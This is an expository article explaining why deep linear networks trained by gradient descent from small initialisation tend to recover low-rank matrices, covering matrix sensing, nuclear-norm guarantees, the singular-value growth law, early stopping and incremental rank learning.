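# Why deep linear networks trained from small initialisation recover low-rank matrices

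## The problem: recovering a low-rank matrix from few measurements

Low-rank matrix recovery is the problem of reconstructing an unknown matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries, assuming that the matrix has low rank (roughly, that a few underlying factors generate all its rows and columns). The classical method is a convex optimisation designed to favour low rank. A deep linear network represents the unknown matrix as a product of several weight matrices, which start near zero and are adjusted by gradient descent until the product fits the measurements. Nothing built into this method favours low rank. The product can have any rank, and many high-rank matrices would fit the measurements equally well, yet training often ends at the low-rank one. Researchers have spent most of a decade studying why this happens and when it doesn't.

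### Rank, measurements and missing information

The rank of a matrix is the maximum number of linearly independent rows, which equals the maximum number of linearly independent columns. Every d×d matrix W has a singular value decomposition W = Σₖ σₖuₖvₖᵀ, where the uₖ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, as are the vₖ, and σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values. The rank equals the number of nonzero singular values. Numerical procedures rarely produce exact zeros, so in practice a matrix is called low-rank if a few of its singular values are large and the rest are negligible.

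Matrix sensing is the problem of recovering an unknown d×d target matrix W* of rank r from m measurements. Each measurement is an inner product yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, W*⟩, the sum of the entrywise products of W* and a known matrix Aᵢ. Matrix completion is the special case in which each Aᵢ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each measurement reveals one entry of W*. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) gives the example of film ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each film. Users rate only a few films, and the company wants to know the missing ratings. Low rank is plausible here because a few factors may account for most of people's tastes.

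The squared loss records how badly a candidate W fits:

ℓ(W) = ½ Σᵢ (⟨Aᵢ, W⟩ − yᵢ)²

It is zero exactly when W reproduces every measurement.

A d×d matrix has d² entries, but a matrix of rank r < d can be specified with fewer numbers, so fewer than d² measurements could be enough to recover it. Its singular value decomposition has r singular values and, on each side, r perpendicular unit vectors. The first unit vector takes d − 1 numbers, the second takes d − 2 because it must also be perpendicular to the first, and so on, for a total of dr − r(r+1)/2 on each side. Together with the singular values, this gives r(2d − r) degrees of freedom. For d = 20 and r = 2, that is 76 numbers instead of 400, and for d = 100 and r = 5, it is 975 instead of 10,000.

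A couple of thousand measurements might well be enough to determine a 100×100 matrix of rank 5, but minimising the squared loss alone is not enough to find it. If N is any matrix with ⟨Aᵢ, N⟩ = 0 for every i, then W* + N fits the measurements exactly as well as W* does. Such matrices N form a space of dimension at least d² − m. With 2,000 measurements of a 100×100 matrix, there are therefore at least 8,000 independent directions in which W* can change without raising the loss.

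Suppose the top row of a 2×2 matrix is (1, 2), the bottom left entry is 3, and the bottom right entry x is missing. Every value of x fits the known entries, but if the matrix has rank 1, the bottom row must be three times the top row, so x = 6. Gradient descent on the four entries directly, starting from zero, ends with x = 0 because the loss does not depend on x. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) give the general argument in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*. The gradient of ℓ is always a combination of the Aᵢ, so W, starting from zero, stays in their span. If W reaches zero loss, it is the fitting matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). In matrix completion, that matrix has a zero in every missing entry, which is worthless as a prediction.

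### Nuclear-norm minimisation and its guarantees

The obvious remedy is to look for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the measurements, but this problem is NP-hard, and the exact algorithms that Candès and Recht knew of take time doubly exponential in d. The classical method therefore replaces rank, the number of non-zero singular values, with the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007) explain in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* that the nuclear norm is the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank on matrices whose singular values are all at most 1. Because it is convex, standard software for semidefinite programming can minimise it over the fitting matrices.

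The two problems can have different answers. In the 2×2 example, the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1, where it equals 5, while the rank-1 completion x = 6 has nuclear norm √50, about 7.1. Minimising the nuclear norm therefore doesn't recover the rank-1 matrix from these three entries. A guarantee of recovery needs conditions on the measurements, the target, or both.

For matrix sensing the usual condition is the restricted isometry property, or RIP. Write 𝒜(W) for the list of the m measurements of W. The measurements satisfy RIP of order k with constant δ if

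(1 − δ)‖W‖_F ≤ ‖𝒜(W)‖ ≤ (1 + δ)‖W‖_F

for every W of rank at most k, where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. (Many authors square the three norms, which changes the constants and little else.) In words, measuring a low-rank matrix roughly preserves its size.

If RIP of order 2r holds with any δ below 1, W* is the only matrix of rank r or less that fits the data. The difference between two such matrices would have rank at most 2r and measurements that are all zero, which RIP rules out for any nonzero matrix. Recht and colleagues also prove that if the constant of order 5r is below 1/10, W* is the minimiser of the nuclear norm among matrices that fit the data. Measurement matrices with independent Gaussian entries, suitably scaled, meet the condition with overwhelming probability once m exceeds a constant times rd log d, which is only a logarithmic factor above the number of degrees of freedom.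 Checking RIP for a given set of measurements is at least as hard as rank minimisation, so in practice one relies on the measurements being random.

Matrix completion cannot satisfy RIP unless every entry is observed, because a matrix whose only non-zero entry is unobserved has rank 1 but all its measurements are zero. Candès and Recht point out that no method can recover such a target, and that an observer who sees a random 90% of the entries will see only zeros 10% of the time. Recovery also fails when a row has no observed entries, even for a rank-1 target, because the data don't determine that row's scale.

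Their answer is to require incoherence, which means that the singular vectors spread over many coordinates. For an r-dimensional subspace U, with P_U the projection onto it and eᵢ the i-th coordinate vector, they define the coherence

μ(U) = (d/r) maxᵢ ‖P_U eᵢ‖²

The coherence μ ranges from 1, when all coordinate axes have equally long projections onto U, to d/r, when U contains a coordinate axis. A matrix is incoherent if μ is small for both its column space and its row space. The theorem also requires a bound on the largest entry of Σₖ uₖvₖᵀ. If W* meets these conditions and the observed positions are uniformly random, the minimum nuclear-norm solution equals W* with high probability when m ≥ C·d^1.2·r·log d, provided the rank is not too large. Replacing d^1.2 with d^1.25 extends the result to every rank. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) later reduced the required number of entries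 to near the optimum. Because the constant C is unspecified, the theorem shows how the requirement grows with d but not how many entries are needed for a particular size, such as d = 100.

### The same problem with a product of matrices

A deep linear network replaces the single unknown W by a product

W = W_L W_{L−1} ⋯ W₁

where L is the depth. As a neural network it is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix and passes on the result, without the non-linear activation function that ordinary networks apply between layers. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, use the name deep matrix factorisation when the product has to solve a sensing or completion problem. One could force low rank by making some inner dimension small. The interesting case is the opposite one, full width, where every factor is d×d. Then the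 product can equal any matrix whatever (let W₁ be that matrix and the rest identities), so the factorisation excludes nothing. At depth 3 and d = 100 there are 30,000 weights, with perhaps 2,000 measurements to fit. The model is heavily overparameterised, meaning that it has room for matrices of every rank and so for a great many solutions.

Training minimises φ(W₁, …, W_L) = ℓ(W_L⋯W₁) with no penalty term. Gradient descent repeats the step

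W_j ← W_j − η ∂φ/∂W_j

for all factors at once, with a small step size η. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the factors follow the differential equation dW_j/dt = −∂φ/∂W_j. Most of the theory concerns gradient flow, because a differential equation is easier to analyse than a long sequence of finite steps.

The factorisation changes the path of gradient descent but not the set of matrices that fit the measurements. Let G be the gradient of ℓ at W, which plain descent on the entries would follow. At depth 2 the gradient for W₁ is W₂ᵀG and the gradient for W₂ is GW₁ᵀ, so each factor's update depends on the current value of the other. The product can therefore leave the span of the Aᵢ, and unobserved entries in a completion problem need not stay at zero. Training cannot start with both factors at exactly zero, because both gradients vanish there and the factors would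 never move. Researchers start from small random matrices or small multiples of the identity. Let α be the scale of the initial product, so that each of L equally sized factors has scale about α^(1/L). "Small initialisation" then means small α, and many theorems concern the limit as α goes to zero.

Gunasekar and colleagues tested recovery on a symmetric 50×50 matrix of rank 2 that was positive semidefinite (with no negative eigenvalues). They made 300 random measurements of it, fewer than the 1,275 free entries of a symmetric matrix that size. They wrote W = UUᵀ, with U a full 50×50 matrix, and gradient descent on U from close to zero recovered the target well. For comparison, they found another solution that fits the same data by running gradient descent on the entries of W. When they started narrower factorisations from that solution's singular value decomposition, gradient descent stayed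 at a bad fit, so the starting point matters as well as the factorisation. Arora and colleagues found similar recovery when completing 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. They set all hidden dimensions to 100, and both the step size and the standard deviation of the initial weights to 0.001. Given enough observed entries, factorisations of depth 2, 3 and 4 all did well.

This kind of effect is called implicit bias (or implicit regularisation). A training procedure tends to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others, even though no term in the loss favours them. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that in this case it tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

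Low-rank recovery depends on how the weights are found, at least when the factors are wide. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether nearly all weight settings that fit the data give low-rank products, in which case any way of finding a fit would do. It uses a procedure called Guess & Check, which draws random weights until a draw fits. The paper proves that as the factors grow wider at fixed depth, the fits that Guess & Check finds become no better on unmeasured directions than a single random draw made without checking the data. This is because a product of very wide random factors behaves like a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, whose components along the measured directions carry no information about the others. In experiments with a 5×5 target of rank 1, 15 measurements and depth 2, Guess & Check fell to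 chance level as the width grew, while gradient descent from small weights did well at every width.

Guessing also succeeds when the factorisation is very deep, if the target has rank 1 and norm 1 and the measurements satisfy RIP. A product of many random Gaussian matrices, rescaled to unit norm, is close to a rank-1 matrix, so guessing fails with probability of order 1/L at depth L. The theorem on width fixes in advance how closely a guess must fit the measurements, so it does not rule out that guessing would succeed under a stricter tolerance. Still, for wide and shallow factorisations, the evidence points clearly to gradient descent as the source of the low rank.

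### Why study a network that is only linear

Practical neural networks often have far more weights than training examples and fit their training data perfectly, yet still do well on new data, even without an explicit penalty on complexity. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes the common belief that an implicit bias towards simple solutions is responsible. This belief is hard to test on images or text because there is no agreed measure of how simple a network's behaviour is, or of which kind of simplicity suits the data. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (Razin, 2024) identifies the lack of a suitable measure as a main obstacle to a theory.

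In matrix completion, the observed entries serve as the training set and the hidden entries as the test set, so the error on the hidden entries measures generalisation exactly. Rank is one measure of simplicity, and the experimenter controls the true matrix's rank.

Deep linear networks also share some of the difficulty of training non-linear ones. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, note that a deep linear network can express nothing beyond ordinary least squares, but its loss is non-convex in the weights and its training dynamics are non-linear. Their survey treats plentiful data, where the best product of the weight matrices is unique. With few measurements, the best product may not be unique, so we must also ask which one training selects. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to prioritise the dynamics of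 layered structure over non-linear activations until they have fully explored the limits of that structure.

That is not certain, and some results count against it. A deep linear network computes a single matrix however many layers it has, so it cannot show how depth lets a network represent more complicated functions, or how training behaves when different inputs activate different neurons. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, show that the second limitation matters. They study a two-layer network with two hidden neurons and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, trained on just two examples. For nearly all such data, a network with a rank-1 first layer can fit both examples perfectly, because its two neurons can point in opposite directions and each respond to only one example. But they prove that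 gradient flow, if it reaches zero loss, ends with a first layer of rank 2 when the angle between the inputs is strictly between 90 and 180 degrees, the two target vectors are linearly independent and the weights start small.

The low-rank tendency also appears in some non-linear networks. Timor and colleagues find it in sufficiently deep ReLU networks, for instance when training reaches the fit with the smallest weights, though gradient flow on the squared loss is not known to reach that fit unaided. Razin shows a similar tendency in certain networks with polynomial non-linearities, where the rank that stays low is that of a tensor, an array with more than two indices. The question remains open for the non-linear networks in common use. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, describe a general tendency towards low-complexity solutions in those networks as a conjecture suggested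 by the simplified linear models.

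## How singular values grow, and what depth changes

When gradient flow acts directly on the entries of W, the speed of a singular value does not depend on its size, but in a deep linear network, where it acts on the factors, large singular values move quickly and small ones hardly move. With small initialisation, a few singular values can therefore grow large enough to fit the data while the others are still close to zero.

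### What gradient flow conserves

Let G again be the gradient of ℓ at W. By the chain rule, the j-th factor follows

dW_j/dt = −(W_L⋯W_{j+1})ᵀ G (W_{j−1}⋯W₁)ᵀ

where an empty product stands for the identity. Multiply this equation on the right by W_jᵀ, and multiply the equation for W_{j+1} on the left by W_{j+1}ᵀ. The two right-hand sides are now the same matrix, so

W_{j+1}ᵀ (dW_{j+1}/dt) = (dW_j/dt) W_jᵀ

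Adding its own transpose to each side turns the left into the derivative of W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} and the right into the derivative of W_jW_jᵀ. (A product of a matrix with its own transpose is called a Gram matrix.) The two derivatives agree, so the difference

D_j = W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ

keeps its initial value throughout training. Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022), in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, give a short proof along these lines. The choice of loss plays no part in it, so the result holds for any set of measurements. If the layers are single numbers w₁ and w₂, it means that w₂² − w₁² is constant.

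An initialisation is balanced if every D_j is zero, and gradient flow then keeps it balanced. Setting every factor to α^(1/L) times the identity gives an exactly balanced initialisation. Small random weights are nearly balanced, because the entries of D_j are sums of products of two small weights, and these entries stay that small while the weights grow. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) tracked the ratio of imbalance to weight size in two- and four-layer networks that started unbalanced. The ratio fell during training, mostly because the weights grew, but it never got as low as in networks that started balanced.

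Real training takes finite steps, which conserve D_j only approximately. However, *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) proves that if the layers start with matching singular vectors and equal singular values, gradient descent keeps the singular values exactly equal for as long as the vectors match.

### A closed equation for the product

If D_j is zero, the left singular vectors of layer j can serve as the right singular vectors of layer j+1, and both layers have the same singular values. One can therefore write every layer as W_j = Q_j S Q_{j−1}ᵀ, where the Q's are orthogonal matrices and S is the same diagonal matrix throughout. In the product, the inner Q's cancel:

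W = Q_L S^L Q₀ᵀ

Each singular value σ of the product is thus the L-th power of a singular value s that all the layers share. At depth 3, a singular value of 0.001 in the product corresponds to 0.1 in each layer.

By the product rule, dW/dt is a sum of L terms, one for the movement of each layer. The j-th term is

−(W_L⋯W_{j+1})(W_L⋯W_{j+1})ᵀ G (W_{j−1}⋯W₁)ᵀ(W_{j−1}⋯W₁)

Balance makes the part before G equal to Q_L S^(2(L−j)) Q_Lᵀ, which is a fractional power of WWᵀ. The part after G is likewise a power of WᵀW. The result is

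dW/dt = −Σⱼ (WWᵀ)^((L−j)/L) G (WᵀW)^((j−1)/L)

with j running from 1 to L. Sanjeev Arora, Nadav Cohen and Elad Hazan derived this equation in 2018. It is closed, meaning that the right-hand side depends only on W, since G is itself a function of W. To follow the product, one no longer needs to know the individual factors. At depth 1 the equation reduces to dW/dt = −G, and at depth 2 it reads dW/dt = −(WWᵀ)^½ G − G (WᵀW)^½.

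### The growth law

The speed of a singular value is dσₖ/dt = uₖᵀ(dW/dt)vₖ. The movement of the vectors uₖ and vₖ contributes nothing, because a vector of constant length can only move at right angles to itself. Now put the closed equation into this formula. In the j-th term, the power of WWᵀ acts on uₖ as multiplication by σₖ^(2(L−j)/L), and the power of WᵀW acts on vₖ as multiplication by σₖ^(2(j−1)/L). The two exponents add up to 2 − 2/L whatever j is, so all L terms are equal:

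dσₖ/dt = L · σₖ^(2−2/L) · pₖ, where pₖ = −uₖᵀGvₖ

Arora and colleagues proved this law in 2019. The pull pₖ is the rate at which the loss falls as σₖ increases, with its singular vectors held fixed. For a given W, depth enters the law only through the factor L·σₖ^(2−2/L).

The exponent 2 − 2/L comes from multiplying two factors of s^(L−1), where s is the singular value shared by the layers. The gradient for one layer contains the other L − 1 layers, so s changes at rate s^(L−1)·p. The product's singular value is σ = s^L, which changes L·s^(L−1) times as fast as s. Its rate is therefore L·s^(2L−2)·p, which equals L·σ^(2−2/L)·p.

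Depth makes small singular values change more slowly and large ones change faster. At σ = 0.001, a pull of 1 produces a speed of 1 at depth 1, 0.002 at depth 2, 0.0003 at depth 3 and 0.00013 at depth 4. At σ = 10, the same pull produces speeds of 1, 20, 65 and 126 at those depths.

At depth 2 or more, a singular value of exactly zero stays at zero, and a positive one never reaches zero in finite time. A product that starts with full rank therefore keeps full rank throughout training. Its rank can be low only approximately, or in the limit α → 0.

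The law also depends on the optimiser. Natural gradient flow, for example, corrects each step for how the weights determine the product. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) describes a 2021 result that, under a Gaussian model and a rank condition, this method changes W just as direct optimisation of its entries would. In matrix completion, the unobserved entries then stay where they started. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) derives different dynamics for spectral gradient descent, a simplified form of the optimiser Muon that makes all the singular values of an update equal.

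### How singular vectors align with the gradient

The growth law treats each singular value separately, but the pulls depend on the singular vectors, which can rotate. Let U and V be the matrices with columns uₖ and vₖ. Then UᵀGV is the gradient in the basis of W's singular vectors. Its diagonal entries, which are the pulls with their signs reversed, change the singular values, while its off-diagonal entries rotate the singular vectors.

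The closed equation multiplies the entry of UᵀGV in row i and column k by a sum of powers of σᵢ and σₖ, which is positive as long as both singular values are. The rotation can therefore stop only when every off-diagonal entry is zero, which means the singular vectors of W are also singular vectors of G. Arora and colleagues prove this for depth 2 and above, assuming that the initial singular values are distinct and non-zero. Earlier papers had shown only the converse, that aligned vectors stop rotating. Neither result guarantees that the vectors settle, and with many measurements, G keeps changing direction as training fits some sooner than others.

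*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* found that the off-diagonal terms, which couple different singular directions, were mostly negligible in practice, although a few peaked while the network was learning a new direction. Balance may not be the only way to decouple these directions. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) shows that in a product of matrices, a strong enough separation between singular values forces the singular vectors to align. It applies this result to piecewise-linear networks with a fixed pattern of active neurons.

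### Two directions under constant pulls

A small calculation shows how large the effect of depth can be. Suppose the singular vectors stand still and a singular value feels a constant pull p. Dividing the growth law by σ^(2−2/L) gives

σ^(−(2−2/L)) dσ = L p dt

Integrating from a starting value of α gives three cases:

- At depth 1, σ = α + pt.
- At depth 2, σ = α·e^(2pt).
- At depth 3 and above, σ^(−(1−2/L)) = α^(−(1−2/L)) − (L−2)pt.

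As an example, suppose two directions have pulls of 1 and 0.5, and both singular values start at 0.001. The second value's size when the first reaches 1 depends on depth. At depth 1, the first has gained 0.999 and the second half as much, so the second is about 0.50. At depth 2, the first has grown by a factor of 1,000 and the second by the square root of 1,000, to 0.032. At depth 3, σ^(−1/3) starts at 10 for both and falls at a rate equal to the pull. The first reaches 1 at t = 9, when σ^(−1/3) for the second has fallen by 4.5 to 5.5, so the second is 1/5.5³, or 0.0060. At depth 4, σ^(−1/2) starts at 31.6 for both and falls to 1 for the first and 16.3 for the second, so the second is 0.0038.

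| Depth | Time for the first to reach 1 (α = 0.001) | Second at that time (α = 0.001) | Second when the first reaches 1 (α = 0.000001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.032 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 0.0060 | 0.0000078 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 0.0038 | 0.0000040 |

The last column shows the effect of a smaller start. At depth 1 it makes no difference. At depth 2 the second singular value ends at √α, so it goes to zero with α, but slowly. At depths 3 and 4 it stays within a small multiple of α itself. A smaller start also makes training take longer. With α = 0.000001, the first singular value needs 6.9 units of time at depth 2, 99 at depth 3 and about 500 at depth 4.

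The two directions also separate less cleanly when their pulls are similar. Suppose the pulls are 1 and 0.9 and both singular values start at 0.001. When the first singular value reaches 1, the second is at 0.50 at depth 2, 0.15 at depth 3 and 0.06 at depth 4. With pulls this close, a clean separation requires a much smaller α.

### One measurement

In real training, the pulls fade as the product comes to fit the data. This need not matter if their ratios stay constant, as they do in Arora and colleagues' example of matrix sensing with a single measurement. The loss there is ½(⟨A, W⟩ − y)², and its gradient is δA, where δ = ⟨A, W⟩ − y is the residual. Once the singular vectors have stopped moving, the pull on each singular value is −δ times a singular value of A, up to a sign, so all the pulls shrink in proportion as δ goes to zero.

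Dividing the growth law for one singular value by the law for another cancels δ and leaves the same relation between the two values as in the constant-pull calculation. A common residual changes only how fast both values move along that curve. Suppose both start at α and the pull on the second is half the pull on the first. The second then grows in proportion to the first at depth 1, and in proportion to its square root at depth 2. At depth 3 and above, the second has a ceiling however large the first becomes. The ceiling is 8α at depth 3 and 4α at depth 4.

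For example, let A be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.5, let y = 1, and start the product at 0.001 times the identity. All the matrices stay diagonal, so the singular vectors never rotate. Training stops when σ₁ + 0.5σ₂ = 1. At depth 1 it ends with singular values of about 0.80 and 0.40, a full-rank matrix. At depth 2 it ends with 0.98 and 0.031, and at depth 3 with 0.997 and 0.006. All three solutions fit the measurement perfectly. The deeper ones are nearly rank 1 because growth in the first singular value removed the residual before the second grew much.

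With several measurements, the residuals shrink at different rates, so the ratios between the pulls change and the singular vectors rotate. This calculation is then no longer exact, but the closed equation is still the starting point for the theory that rank rises one step at a time. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) develops that theory for the limit α → 0.

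### Measured trajectories

Arora and colleagues checked the growth law and the alignment on two completion problems. The first was a random 100×100 matrix of rank 5 with 2,000 observed entries. The second used MovieLens 100K, which has 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. They drew 10,000 of these ratings at random to save computing time. They trained full-width factorisations of depth 1, 2 and 3, with the same small step size and initial weights (0.001) as in their recovery experiments, and plotted the ten largest singular values over time.

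At depths 2 and 3, the singular values stayed close to zero at first, then rose quickly after reaching a certain size. The change from slow to fast was sharper at depth 3, and the deeper solutions had effectively lower rank. At depth 2, the diagonal entries of UᵀGV were larger on average than the off-diagonal ones while the singular values were changing, as alignment predicts. Training on 2,000 random Gaussian measurements of a 100×100 matrix gave similar results.

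The random weights were only approximately balanced and the steps were finite, so the predictions hold outside the theorems' exact conditions. The MovieLens run is weaker evidence about recovery, because nobody knows the true rank of the full ratings table, but it shows that the same growth pattern appears on real data.

The weights had the same initial standard deviation at every depth, so the deeper products started out much smaller. For 100×100 matrices, the largest initial singular value should be roughly 0.02 at depth 1, 0.0003 at depth 2 and 0.000003 at depth 3, according to random-matrix theory. Some of the sharper separation at depth 3 could therefore come from a smaller α rather than from depth itself.

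In *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2020) removed this complication in a simpler setting. They fitted a target eigenvalue of 10 at several depths, starting the product at 0.003 each time. The largest change came between depths 1 and 2. Beyond depth 2, greater depth slowed the start and sharpened the later transition, which supports a separate effect of depth.

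### Fully observed targets and early stopping

Chou and colleagues study the case in which every entry of the target W* is known, so the loss is ½‖W − W*‖²_F. Only W* fits the data, but training can still pass through low-rank matrices on the way to it.

They take a symmetric target and start every factor at the same multiple of the identity. (Their α is the scale of each factor, so their α^L is the α used here.) All the factors are then diagonal in the target's eigenbasis, and they stay equal to one another even when the steps are finite. Each eigenvalue λ of the target has its own one-dimensional equation. In gradient flow it is

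dσ/dt = L · σ^(2−2/L) · (λ − σ)

which is the growth law with the pull λ − σ. At depth 2 the solution is an S-shaped logistic curve:

σ(t) = λ / (1 + (λ/α − 1)·e^(−2λt))

At depth 2, a singular value that grows from α to the target eigenvalue λ reaches half of its final value at t = ln(λ/α − 1)/(2λ), so larger eigenvalues are learned first. At depth L ≥ 3, the waiting time is about α^(−(1−2/L))/((L−2)λ) when α is small. This time is inversely proportional to λ, and the gaps between different eigenvalues' waiting times widen as α shrinks.

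One of their experiments uses a 200×200 target of rank 3 with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, depth 2 and a product that starts at 0.0001 times the identity. According to the logistic formula, the three eigenvalues reach half their size at times 0.58, 1.08 and 4.6. At time 2 the first two have nearly converged, while the third has grown only to about 0.005. Stopping training then gives a matrix close to the best rank-2 approximation of the target.

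The authors track this during training with an effective rank, the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value. It starts at 200, since a multiple of the identity has equal singular values, and quickly falls to about 1. Then it climbs to plateaus at 1.5 and 1.6, the effective ranks of the target's best rank-2 and rank-3 approximations. They prove bounds on when each plateau begins and ends, and the plateaus in the experiment matched the predicted intervals.

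The low rank is temporary here. With a small enough step size, gradient descent eventually recovers every positive eigenvalue, so the rank of the result depends on when training stops. In matrix sensing with few measurements, by contrast, training may stop on its own once a low-rank product fits the data. Chou and colleagues note that their setting is not overparameterised in this sense, and they leave a rigorous proof for matrix sensing open.

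If every factor starts at the same positive multiple of the identity, no eigenvalue of the product can cross zero, so gradient descent replaces the target's negative eigenvalues with zeros. Starting one factor slightly smaller than the others solves the problem. For a negative eigenvalue, the corresponding entries of all the factors shrink until the smaller factor's entry passes through zero and changes sign. The product can then grow towards its negative target. The authors conclude that the failure depends on the exactly identical start and would rarely occur in practice.

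### Noise in the target

In May 2026, Wang and Chou asked in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* when these low-rank intervals exist and whether they persist under noise. An interval of rank k must begin after the k-th eigenvalue has converged and end before the next one has grown noticeably. Wang and Chou prove that, at depth 2 and for a target without negative eigenvalues, such an interval exists if the k-th eigenvalue is larger than the next, α and the step size are small enough, and the leading eigenvalues are sufficiently far apart.

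To model noise, Wang and Chou add a symmetric matrix E with Gaussian entries to the target. Training then fits W* + E, and the eigenvalues decouple in the eigenbasis of this noisy matrix. By a standard inequality, each eigenvalue differs from its noiseless counterpart by at most ‖E‖, the largest singular value of the noise. If ‖E‖ is small, each eigenvalue's waiting time therefore shifts only slightly. They prove that a low-rank interval persists under suitable conditions, with an error in effective rank that depends explicitly on the size of the noise.

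The example with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1 shows why this is plausible. Suppose the noise turns some of the zero eigenvalues into 0.1. An eigenvalue that starts at 0.0001 and grows towards 0.1 reaches half that size at about time 34, long after the eigenvalue of 1 has converged. Stopping training between these times keeps most of this noise out of the result.

Early stopping cannot remove the noise in the large eigenvalues or their eigenvectors. Wang and Chou's bound on the recovery error contains ‖E‖ divided by the smallest gap between the target's eigenvalues, so the guarantee becomes weak when two eigenvalues are close. The result still assumes that every entry is observed and that training starts from an identity initialisation, so it does not cover noisy matrix completion.

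### Infinite depth

As L grows, the exponent 2 − 2/L approaches 2. The factor L in front of the growth law would make the speed infinite, but measuring time in units L times shorter removes it. Cohen and colleagues show that the closed equation then has a well-defined limit, in which the sum over layers becomes an integral:

dW/dt = −∫₀¹ (WWᵀ)^(1−τ) G (WᵀW)^τ dτ

In the infinite-depth limit, each singular value follows dσ/dt = σ²p. This equation describes only the product matrix, because the limit has no individual factors whose changes could produce the product's motion.

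In the example with pulls of 1 and 0.5, going beyond depth 4 gains little. In the limit of infinite depth, 1/σ falls from 1,000 at a constant rate for each singular value. When the first reaches 1, the second is at 1/500.5, or 0.0020, compared with 0.0038 at depth 4 and 0.50 at depth 1.

Cohen and colleagues ran simulations whose results are consistent with this. They completed 20×20 matrices from the diagonal entries alone, a problem with solutions of every rank from 1 to 20, and ran about 300 trials at each depth. They measured effective rank as the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after scaling these to sum to 1. At depth 3, the solutions already tended strongly towards low effective rank. At depth 10, the effective ranks were concentrated near 1, and their distribution was almost identical to that at infinite depth.

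Training also favoured some low-rank solutions over others. In a 2×2 problem with diagonal entries 0.587 and 1.447, the rank-1 completions form a hyperbola because their off-diagonal entries must multiply to about 0.85. Over roughly 3,000 runs at each of the depths 5, 10, 20 and infinity, the results clustered along this hyperbola and were densest near the vertices of its two branches, where the off-diagonal entries have equal size.

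The proposed explanation is based on volume. The closed equation is steepest descent under a measure of distance between matrices that treats directions of slow movement as long. Small singular values move slowly, so the space near low-rank matrices is stretched and has a large volume. The volume density grows without limit as a singular value goes to zero, and along the hyperbola it is highest near the vertices. In further small examples, including some in which all the available matrices had the same rank, training again tended to end where the volume was greatest.

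The match is suggestive, but it does not explain why gradient flow would end up where volume is large, since the flow follows a definite path and does not sample matrices in proportion to volume. The 2×2 example does not show that volume is the cause either, because the vertices of the hyperbola are also the rank-1 completions with the smallest nuclear norm. A preference for small norm among rank-1 matrices would produce the same clusters. Cohen and colleagues describe volume as a good candidate for a quantitative theory that does not yet exist.

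## Greedy low-rank learning: one rank at a time

In incremental learning, a model learns the components of its target one after another. In a deep linear network, these components are the singular values and singular vectors of the product of the weight matrices. The product is close to rank 1 for a while, then close to rank 2, and so on. If a low-rank product fits the measurements, training can end before the rank increases further.

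When every entry of the target is known, exact formulas show that the network learns one rank at a time. Such formulas generally don't exist when there are few measurements, so researchers compare gradient flow with an explicit algorithm that adds one rank whenever the current rank is not enough.

### When every entry is observed

When a depth-2 network has a symmetric target W* with distinct positive eigenvalues μ₁ > μ₂ > … and its product matrix starts at α times the identity, each eigenvalue of the product follows the logistic curve derived earlier. For small α, it stays near zero until a switching time of about log(1/α)/(2μ), then rises to the corresponding target eigenvalue μ. With α = 10⁻⁶ and target eigenvalues of 4 and 1, the switching times are near 1.7 and 6.9. At time 4, the first eigenvalue has converged and the second is only 0.003, so the product is almost exactly rank 1.

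The rise from 10% to 90% of μ takes 2.2/μ units of time regardless of α, but the wait before it grows with log(1/α). At α = 10⁻¹², the two eigenvalues rise near times 3.5 and 13.8, each as fast as before. With time measured in units of log(1/α), the curves therefore approach steps as α goes to zero. Between the k-th step and the next, the product tends to the best rank-k approximation of W*.

Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, prove a limit of this kind for two-layer linear networks that predict several outputs from correlated inputs. Each component jumps from zero to its final value at a time inversely proportional to its singular value in the matrix of input–output correlations. Between jumps, the network solves the regression problem with a cap on rank, and each jump raises the cap by one. Gidel et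 al. prove a similar result for gradient descent with small enough finite steps. A single-layer model trained on the same data learns all the components at once.

The theorems assume that the weights start with the singular vectors of the input–output correlations, and that the correlations among the inputs share those vectors almost exactly. The continuous-time theorem allows only a mismatch that shrinks faster than any power of α.

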